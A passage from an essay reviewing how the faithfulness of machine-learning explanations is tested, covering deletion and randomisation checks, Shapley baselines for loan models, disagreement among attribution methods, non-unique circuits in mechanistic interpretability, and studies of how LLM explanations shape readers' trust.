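In experiments on an image classifier, Picard and colleagues found the same instability and a trade-off behind it, in which the replacements that removed the most information also produced the most unnatural images. Unnatural images can badly mislead this kind of test because even completely black inputs can produce high confidence, according to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treats deletion scores as complementary rather than definitive evidence of what a model relies on. That seems right, because a comprehensiveness score of 0.60 means little unless the tester also reports what replaced the missing features.

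### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. A neural network's parameters hold what it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation that depends on that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Starting at the output end, they randomised one layer after another until nothing learned remained, and compared the new highlights with the original ones at each step.

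Some methods, such as the plain gradient, passed this test. The plain gradient measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and it gave very different highlights once the network was random. Guided BackProp, a popular variant, produced much the same picture of a bird whether or not the network could recognise birds. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that such pictures resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. This explains why people had found them convincing, since a person would also look at the bird's outline.

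Their experiments also show that judging an explanation by its visible shape is unreliable. With another method, Integrated Gradients, the bird stayed visible after they had randomised several parts of the network. But the signs of the pixels' scores stopped matching the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so pixels that had counted for "bird" could now count against it.

An explanation can pass the randomization test without being correct. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls a change in the explanation necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent result on the test, because one batch of noise never resembles the next. They also found that Guided BackProp, which had clearly failed the test, did much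 better than the plain gradient in tests that cover up parts of the image.

Binder and colleagues trace some of this conflict to the randomisation itself. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever happens in the layers above. A faithful explanation should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised, but the test can mark it down for not changing. They conclude that researchers shouldn't rank methods by this test. Their argument about the lake no longer applies once every layer is random, though, and Guided BackProp's explanations barely changed even then.

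The test is still useful for catching overconfidence in newer methods. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity down into many separate features. Researchers typically have another language model describe each feature in words, then score how well the description predicts where in a text the feature is active. Heap and colleagues found that these scores were often similar for trained models and models with random parameters. The descriptions of a random model could still be accurate because many of its features respond to one particular word, so a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

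### One model, three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case where no explanation can satisfy all the measures. The model has four features and gives the full input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of this output each give every feature a number, and each gives its two highest numbers to a different pair of features.

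They evaluate the explanations on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and *infidelity*. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the model's score predicted from an explanation's numbers and the actual change. Here, they compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and the other two measures by removing or keeping the top two features together.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
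|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure, even though none of the measures is wrong and nothing about the model is in doubt. Features 3 and 4 do best on comprehensiveness because they can stand in for each other. Removing either one barely changes the model's score, but removing both lowers it from 20 to 1.

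Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement by breaking every measure into three choices. The first is what the explanation claims about the model. For example, "the long loan and the low balance" could mean that the refusal depended on those features, or that they were enough for a refusal. The second is which comparisons bear on the claim, including which features to remove together and what to replace them with. The third is how to combine the results, for instance by averaging them or by checking whether predicted and actual changes correlate. The researchers rewrote eight published measures in these terms, and each one ranked explanations exactly as it had before.

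They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but a list of features doesn't determine what that claim is. It is therefore a mistake to look for the one correct measure. Evaluators should say which claim they are testing and why it matters for the intended use.

This is persuasive for the measures they study, but it depends partly on which measures they chose. They include only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it isn't surprising that all eight treat the model's behaviour as the standard of accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a different standard, in which the steps of an explanation should match a network's activations layer by layer. Critics whom Bhan and colleagues cite similarly object that behavioural tests of language models' explanations measure self-consistency,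 not faithfulness. This dispute is about what faithfulness is, so specifying the claim more precisely won't end it.

The question "Is this explanation faithful?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the details, but that does not support the constitutive reading either, because the forest's branching rules still determine the score it gives any input.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are mainly meant to discourage discrimination, by making lenders account for their decisions, and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

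Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons by grouping related features into factors, such as credit history, and comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. A version of SHAP then divides the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so the natural reference applicant is a person who only just qualified. An example in the official interpretation makes a similar comparison, and applicants can learn more from the standard they narrowly missed than from a comparison with somebody far above it. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

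It is much harder to say how points should be divided when factors work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points to each of the combined factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet fixing either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

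Ranking factors by how much the score would improve if each were fixed alone fails when a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one does not improve the score, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both this case and the earlier one. They conclude that the law and purpose of the notices support a reference close to the approval threshold, and that anyone who divides joint effects in the Wells Fargo way still has to justify it. This result is modest but useful to an auditor, who would otherwise see only that the procedure follows a respectable formula.

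### Measures that need an observer

A computer can calculate comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity and the results of randomisation tests without anybody reading the explanation. *Simulatability* is different. It concerns how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Since an observer might predict well anyway, researchers measure the improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, write it as:

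*simulatability gain* = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If a loan officer correctly predicts 70% of a model's decisions without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which here is 30 points, so the explanations provide a third of the possible improvement.

Hase and Bansal ran an early test of this kind with 32 students. In one version, the students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made their predictions again. In another version, they saw an explained example and predicted the model's output on an altered copy of it. Hase and Bansal didn't ask for predictions on the explained examples themselves, because some explanations show the model's output.

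Of the five kinds of explanation tested, few clearly helped. LIME raised the students' accuracy by about 11 points when the model predicted people's incomes from a table of facts, but by only 1 point when it judged movie reviews. The margins of error were mostly around 9 points or more in either direction, so several of the other explanations may have helped by too little for a study this small to detect. The students' ratings of the explanations' quality didn't predict which ones helped them. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning, since people can be poor judges of an explanation even when they are the ones using it.

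Simulatability follows the rule against letting human judgement into the measurement of faithfulness, because observers predict the model's outputs instead of rating the explanation, and their predictions can be checked against the actual outputs. The gain in accuracy still depends on the observer, though, so a low gain is hard to interpret. The explanation may be wrong about the model, or the observer may have misread it or already known the pattern. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as observers and found that the explanations improved these observers' predictions, but an applicant who reads the same text may understand it differently.

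The shaded loan form shows that tests without an observer can miss differences in what explanations tell their readers. The form and the list of SHAP numbers name the same three features, so their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are identical. Both could score perfectly, even though the single-colour form doesn't show that the credit history helped. Asking readers of each to predict the forest's score after a change in the credit history would probably reveal this difference. Deletion tests can't reveal it, because they measure which features mattered to the model and not what readers came to believe about them.

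Readers influence deletion tests indirectly, because whoever chooses between comprehensiveness and sufficiency has to decide what people will take a list of features to claim. The test then shows whether that claim is true of the model, but not whether people actually read the list that way, and researchers seldom find out. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers matched their own in 88% of a small sample of 25. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users.

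## How an explanation method selects what it shows of a model

A faithfulness test starts from a finished explanation, after somebody has chosen which features the explanation can include, what to compare the applicant with, and how to reduce the model's behaviour to a few numbers. The selective reading is a claim about these choices, so researchers can test it before anyone reads the explanation.

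### One approval, two baselines

SHAP numbers are *Shapley values*, or estimates of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players of a game. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) defines a player's share as its "average marginal contribution". In SHAP, the players are the model's input features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and that of a *baseline*, the case the applicant is compared with. The method starts from the baseline and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. It then averages each feature's changes over all possible orders of switching.

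Suppose a loan model has two inputs, each either 1 or 0. The first, *x*₁, is 1 for people with a steady income. The second, *x*₂, is 1 for people who have never defaulted on a loan. The model's score is *x*₁ × *x*₂, and it approves only people who score 1, meaning those who have a steady income and have never defaulted.

The baseline for this applicant is someone who has neither, (0,0), and scores 0. Switching income first leaves the score at 1 × 0 = 0, so income contributes 0. Switching the default history next raises the score to 1, so the default history contributes 1. In the other order, the default history contributes 0 and income contributes 1. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

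The applicant can also be compared with the baseline (0,1), someone who has no steady income but has never defaulted. This person also scores 0. Switching income to the applicant's value raises the score to 1 × 1 = 1, whether income is switched first or last. Switching the default history changes nothing, because neither person has defaulted. Income's average effect is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the default history's is 0.

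| Baseline applicant | Steady income | No past default |
|---|---|---|
| Has neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has only the clean history | 1 | 0 |
| Has only the steady income | 0 | 1 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the question differs. The top row explains why the model approved this applicant rather than someone with neither a clean history nor a steady income. The middle row explains why it approved this applicant rather than someone with an equally clean history but no steady income. The 0 for defaults in that row means that the two people don't differ on defaults, not that the model ignores them.

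SHAP usually averages over many baselines. If half of the reference applicants have neither advantage and half have only the clean history, income gets 0.75 and default history gets 0.25. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that these numbers explain why a score differs from the model's average score, which may not be the score of any real case. If a loan model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and approves 30% of applicants, its average score is 0.3, which no applicant can receive. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person receiving the explanation should choose the reference cases deliberately rather than treat them as a technical detail.

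### What the other choices hide

In Ihde's terms, the baseline (0,1) amplifies income and reduces the default history to nothing. Averaging over orders is also a reduction, because the resulting Shapley values show how much credit each feature gets but not whether the features depend on each other. For a second loan model, whose score is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, the same applicant again gets 0.5 for each feature against the baseline (0,0). But if the applicant lost their steady income, the original model's score would fall to 0 and the second model's only to 0.5. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* recovers some of this information by also reporting what each player contributes when it joins first and when it joins last. Those figures are 0 and 1 for each feature in the original loan model, and both are 0.5 in the second.

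As with deletion tests, someone also has to decide what it means for a feature to be missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. The *marginal* approach replaces a missing feature with values from reference cases, regardless of the applicant's other features, while the *conditional* approach uses values that are likely given those other features. The two agree only when the features are statistically independent.

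Suppose a model approves everyone with a steady income and ignores the postcode on the application form. Half of all applicants live in the north of the city, and they are exactly the people with steady incomes. For an approved applicant, the marginal approach gives income 0.5 and postcode 0. The conditional approach gives each 0.25, because knowing the postcode is enough to infer the income. The marginal numbers show that the model ignores postcode, but they don't show that its decisions divide the city in two. The conditional numbers reflect that division, but they give half the credit to a feature the model never uses. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports that researchers describe this as a choice between being "true to the model or true to the data".

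Another choice is how to divide the model's inputs into features. Patel's model predicts from census records whether a person earns over $50,000. It has 12 recognisable features, but internally these become 106 columns, because each category, such as each occupation, has its own column. A method that explained the columns would give 15 separate numbers for occupation, and none of them could make the top three even if occupation as a whole mattered most.

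Patel tested a subtler change of vocabulary by replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without altering the trained model, a random forest. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2. He explained the same 120 predictions with LIME and with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Both methods involve chance, so he compared the effect of banding with the effect of rerunning the method. Banding changed KernelSHAP's number for age by more than rerunning did in all six ways of banding he tried, but this was true of LIME's number in only two. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in KernelSHAP's number for age with no change in the predicted class, though the ranking of features hardly changed.

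Patel shows that the numbers changed because the inputs being compared had changed, so the change isn't evidence that SHAP is unreliable. For KernelSHAP, banding is exactly equivalent to explaining the original forest's output for a person with a rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded.

LIME selects further because its numbers describe a *surrogate*, a weighted sum that it fits around a single case. To fit it, LIME scores altered copies of the case with the original model and gives closer copies more weight. Fitting a weighted sum to all four possible applicants of the first loan model, counted equally, gives −0.25 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. This surrogate shows that both features help, but not that neither helps without the other. It also gives an applicant with neither feature a score of −0.25, which the real model cannot produce. LIME's weighting would change these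 numbers, but no weighted sum can match the loan model on all four applicants.

Even a surrogate that matched every output of a model might rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of separately trained models that made the same predictions. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of their three most important features, and 8% had none of the three in common. In one pair, sex was among the top three features for only one of the models. These models were not surrogates, but the result shows that matching outputs are weak evidence that two models rely on the same features.

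### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods conflict when explaining the same prediction. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets, then compared the methods' top features and the order and signs of those features. For a neural network that predicts reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit records, which have twenty features. On news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words in the same positions.

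Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations conflict in their work. One had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a follow-up study, 86% of the answers about how to resolve such conflicts were either arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. This is expected, since the first pair measures how the score responds to a slight change in a feature, while the second estimates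 how much of the score the feature accounts for. If a model's score stops rising with income above €60,000, income may account for most of the score of someone earning €90,000, even though another €100 would add nothing.

But explanation methods don't disagree only because they answer different questions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so methods may go wrong in different ways. Chance also contributes. Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP between runs. Pratama and Tseng found that owning a home, the most important feature under LIME, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rankings alone could not show whether the two methods answered different questions or at least one was wrong.

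One response is to trust what several methods agree on, as *XALIGN* (2026) does for a credit model. TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME gave consistent signs for loan length and amount, but only partly agreed about age. TreeSHAP and LIME gave several middle and higher age groups negative values, while KernelSHAP put them close to neutral. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative than it seems because methods can miss the same thing. For the first loan model, the Shapley values against (0,0) and the surrogate's weights are all 0.5, and neither explanation shows that the applicant needed both advantages.

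### The realist reply

Realists about explanation hold that there are facts about a model that an explanation can get right or wrong. They can still accept that every attribution depends on a baseline, a vocabulary and a rule for missing features. The time it takes to get to the station also depends on where you start and whether you walk, but once those are settled, the answer is the same whoever asks. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* makes the same point about Shapley values. Once someone has stated the players, the reference and the scale of the score, "the division is settled".

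The baseline table supports this reply because its rows don't contradict each other, and anyone who knows the loan model's four possible outputs can calculate them all. So does the fact that an attribution can be wrong. For example, a program that gave the default history 0.3 against the baseline (0,1) would have a bug. When KernelSHAP's numbers vary between runs, Patel can call the variation noise because the method estimates an exact value.

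Asking more questions can also recover what one selection hides. A set of Shapley values adds up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, so anyone who knows the applicant's score can work out the baseline's. With the three baselines in the table, a reader could reconstruct everything the loan model does. A real model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to do this, but there is still a fact about what it does with each one. On this view, an explanation still reveals part of what the model does, even though selection limits how much.

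One worry is that the model doesn't determine which question to ask. A lender who wanted to play down the importance of past defaults could compare every applicant with people who had never defaulted. Patel notes that earlier research on SHAP raised a similar concern, that someone could choose age bands that make a discriminatory model look neutral. The realist should concede that choosing a question is a practical and sometimes a moral decision. But the lender's choice conceals something only because the model relies on defaults.

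More seriously, the reply covers only attributions for which someone has specified the question being answered. Sarpong and Commey maintain that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want researchers to report their assumptions with every result. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, complains that despite thousands of papers, the field has not agreed on a definition of feature attribution. A list of "important features" with no stated baseline may therefore be too vague to be true or false.

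The explanation also reveals less about how a model works than it might appear to. The loan model multiplies two numbers in one step. It doesn't add income and then the default history, so the 0.5 describes how its outputs compare, not a stage of its computation. People who want to know how a model reaches its outputs have to examine its internal computation.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

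Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests identify a single explanation of this kind. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately for the two cases in which one input is 1 and the other is 0.

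The network was small enough for the researchers to search its circuits exhaustively. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate result in the algorithm with its value for a different input, made the corresponding replacement in the network, and checked that the two still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

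The totals somewhat exaggerate the problem, since circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. But even two different algorithms passing the same test would challenge the realist view. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, yet involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The realist therefore can't reply that the explanations address different questions, as they could with the baselines.

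Different circuits, or sets of connections, in a language model can also perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2, an early language model, identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. They searched for circuits that could do this with the rest of the network switched off, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 connections. Over 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

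Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody should call any such circuit *the* mechanism, although each is causally relevant. But some of their results suggest that some connections matter more than others. The 11 shared connections were over 90% accurate by themselves, and three of them alone were 86.7% accurate. Switching off any two of those three in the full model cut its accuracy from 100% to about 31%. Chen and colleagues reply that when they split the task into its two sentence patterns, they found accurate circuits for each that used none of the three. But the full model may not rely on a circuit that can do the task in isolation, and the drop to 31% suggests that the alternatives could not simply take over.

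A realist can say that non-uniqueness is sometimes a fact about the model. If either of two groups of neurons is enough to change an answer, the correct and unique explanation is that either is enough. For example, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and overwrote the activity of 12 chosen neurons with their activity during the first step alone. This usually changed the model's preferred answer, for instance from "Paris" to "France". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Random groups of 12 never changed the answer. The models therefore had some redundancy, but not every explanation was equally good.

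Another realist response is that circuits that look different may perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. In the largest model, only about a quarter of the connections recurred in all three searches with the same kind of word. Yet the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data, and connections that recurred for most kinds of word recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. The mechanism therefore looks stable at a coarser level, although the exact connections in any one circuit depend partly on the particular search that found it.

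Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) disputes that this holds in general. He ran thousands of searches for circuits behind the GPT-2 behaviour that Chen and colleagues studied, varying seven choices that a competent analyst could defend, and turned each circuit into a standard statement for a regulator. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers and 44% in its late layers. The circuits also got different examples right, so they were not one mechanism described in different words. However, their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on their size, and a circuit that does little better than guessing is a poor explanation rather than a rival to a good one. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statements, 27% of pairs still differed,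 which is too much for an auditor.

Some of this instability may be a measurement problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out that a component's effect has an exact value once researchers fix the input and how they disturb it. This is the realist reply applied to the inside of a network. But the effect varies widely between inputs, and a circuit summarises many inputs, so small changes in the data can produce a different circuit. Better estimates could remove some of this variation, but not *non-identifiability*, where several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

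The tiny network remains the hardest case for the realist, because its rival explanations name different algorithms and remained after an exhaustive search. The realist could argue that the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter ones, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, but they doubt that a preference for simpler circuits would be enough to single out one explanation. Alternatively, the realist could accept that there may be no fact about which of the algorithms the network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea that a network already contains its ideal explanation would then be hard to maintain, at least where that explanation is supposed to be a single algorithm. The network's weights, and its activations for any given input, would still be definite, and they would still rule out any algorithm that failed the tests.

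## How explanations change what readers conclude and do

Analysts decide what an explanation can show, but readers still have to interpret it. Clearly, explanations sometimes change what people believe and do.

The cause of the change is less obvious. Readers may respond to information about the model, in which case accurate explanations should improve their judgment. Or they may respond to form, such as fluent prose, neat structure or length, in which case an explanation with no information about the model could be just as convincing.

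### Four transparencies over one map

Benjamin and colleagues applied mediation theory directly to machine-learning explanations in a workshop at a natural history institution. They wanted to see how different explanations of their map of research projects would affect staff's interpretation of it.

They printed the numbers of 81 projects on a card and supplied a book with each project's title and abstract. Six members of staff, whose jobs ranged from research to exhibition design, worked in pairs for three hours. The staff could lay four transparent sheets over the card. One sheet showed, under each project, the five words from its abstract that had most influenced its position. Another showed the most influential words for each *cluster*, a group of projects whose abstracts the software had found similar. A third showed the clusters as coloured regions. The fourth, which looked like a grey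 relief map, used light and dark areas to show how well each project fitted its cluster.

Participants used both keyword sheets mainly to complete the tasks, by comparing the printed words with words they had highlighted in the abstracts. One participant thought the pair's own keywords were better but finished the task with the printed ones. The word "zoology" caused more trouble because it appeared in two clusters, and a participant objected that zoology was too large a topic at the institution to be placed that way. Zoology is also a department there, so staff saw the word, which the software had treated as data, as a statement about their workplace.

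The coloured regions led people to look for a hierarchy. One participant wondered whether the green cluster contained research results and the red one research. Another thought the green cluster looked "geological", which would make it mostly the work of one department. The software had no such categories and only measured how similar the abstracts were. One pair seems to have brought the idea of a hierarchy with them. When the researchers later asked everyone to build a model of research at the institution out of clay, string and pins, this pair decided within ten seconds to rebuild the organisation chart.

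The relief map was the sheet that got participants talking about the algorithm. One pointed out a place where the algorithm was "not so sure" and noticed trenches between clusters where "the machine doesn't know where to go". Another saw that a project could fit its cluster badly even though its keywords matched the cluster's. This was true of the model, and the keyword sheets would have hidden it. But the relief map also led two of the three pairs to think, wrongly, that a project with a good fit was a leading example that the rest of the cluster followed.

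Six people are enough to show that these inferences happen. The same people looked at the same map throughout, so it's reasonable to think the sheets contributed to the changes in how they talked. But the workshop had no control condition, and each task introduced a new sheet, so practice or the wording of the tasks could account for some of the differences. The researchers who had proposed the hypothesis also watched the pairs and coded the transcripts.

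Their predictions were not especially accurate either. They sorted interpretations with a scheme adapted from the philosopher of technology Christoph Hubig, which distinguishes reliance on familiar ways of doing things, firm beliefs about one's institution, and new ideas. Before the workshop, they wrote down which of these they expected each sheet to bring out. Judging by their own summary, only the prediction for the project keywords clearly came true. The workshop therefore gives little reason to think designers can foresee how an explanation will affect its readers.

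### Explanations without information

Researchers were running controlled experiments on explanations well before chatbots were common. Benjamin and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted explanations too readily, even when the explanations were random or unrelated to the algorithm and so worked rather like placebos. Expertise in machine learning did not reliably prevent this.

The literature review in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes other early results. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing a system's confidence helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions.

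Language models made the problem more pressing because they can write a fluent explanation of almost anything. According to the same review, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with faithful ones when they saw only one kind. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when its answers come with its default explanations. Kim and colleagues reported the same year that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, although people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies.

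A placebo result shows that an explanation can change readers' minds without containing any information about the model, but readers may still use such information when they have it. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that readers sometimes notice an explanation's content, since an inconsistency is a fault in that content.

### Judging answers that readers cannot check

Palod and colleagues ran their own experiment in 2026 with people who would have to depend on the explanation. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each judged whether DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered eight problems correctly. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for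 every correct judgment.

Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of that text by a different model. The remaining two groups saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One group's explanations argued that the answer was correct (one-sided), and the other's gave reasons for and against it (two-sided).

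| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | not asked |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
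| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the reasoning text accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They also judged correctly as often as readers of two-sided explanations. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations really help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

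Palod and colleagues' main measure is *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge. But the other groups presumably had equally limited knowledge, so the natural conclusion is that the explanations helped.

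One-sided explanations and reasoning text made people more likely to accept an answer. Only half the answers were right, but people accepted 66.0% of all answers when they read one-sided explanations and 64.5% when they read reasoning text, compared with 57.3% when they read either two-sided explanations or no explanation. This difference matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer could poison a patient, while rejecting a right one only means asking a pharmacist, a two-sided explanation is the better choice, even though reasoning text leads to as many correct judgments overall.

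All of these differences are uncertain. The researchers compared the two-sided explanation with each of the other conditions on three outcomes: overall accuracy, acceptance of wrong answers and acceptance of right ones. Two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. The odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Both effects are small by the usual standards (Cohen's *h* of 0.15 and 0.22, respectively). With twelve comparisons, one of the two could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the researchers did not test reasoning text or one-sided explanations against the answer alone, and their main claim depends on that comparison.

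### Feeling that one understands the model

The last column of the table shows how often participants said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided explanation scored highest, at 83.0%, although it contained no information about how R1 reached its answer. DeepSeek V3 wrote it from only the problem and R1's answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The text that R1 produced on the way to its answer scored lowest. Both scores differed significantly from that of the two-sided explanation (p < 0.001).

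So people's sense of understanding the model depended heavily on the explanation's form. A tidy argument for an answer reads like an account of how someone arrived at it, while real reasoning text is full of restarts and repeated checks. This result suggests that if a lender asked applicants whether they now understood its model, they might well say yes after reading an explanation by someone who had never seen the model.

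Participants who felt they understood also accepted the answer more often. Those who found the reasoning text helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, and those who did not accepted 35.6%. But their judgment of the answer may have affected how helpful they found the reasoning, rather than the reverse, because the researchers asked about helpfulness afterwards. Someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

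Length doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in how often people accepted answers. They accepted slightly more answers with the one-sided explanations, which were limited to 250 words, than with the much longer reasoning text. They accepted fewer with the summaries (58.5%) than with the full text, so length may have had some effect, but the summaries also left out steps.

Although people were easily misled about how the model worked, the explanations still improved their judgments, probably because a text can contain useful information about the *problem* without containing reliable information about the *model*. Someone who knows school mathematics can follow part of a derivation and notice that a step looks wrong, whoever wrote it. Anyone who considers only an explanation's form and its information about the model could easily miss this possibility.

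The two-sided explanations may have worked partly in this way and partly as a warning. Palod and colleagues give an example for an integral that R1 had solved correctly. The case against the answer lists slips that somebody might make in nearly any calculation, such as a sign error, but doesn't point to any in R1's solution. If the explanations had only reminded people to be careful, though, people should have accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. They accepted somewhat more right answers than the group without explanations, but this difference was not significant.

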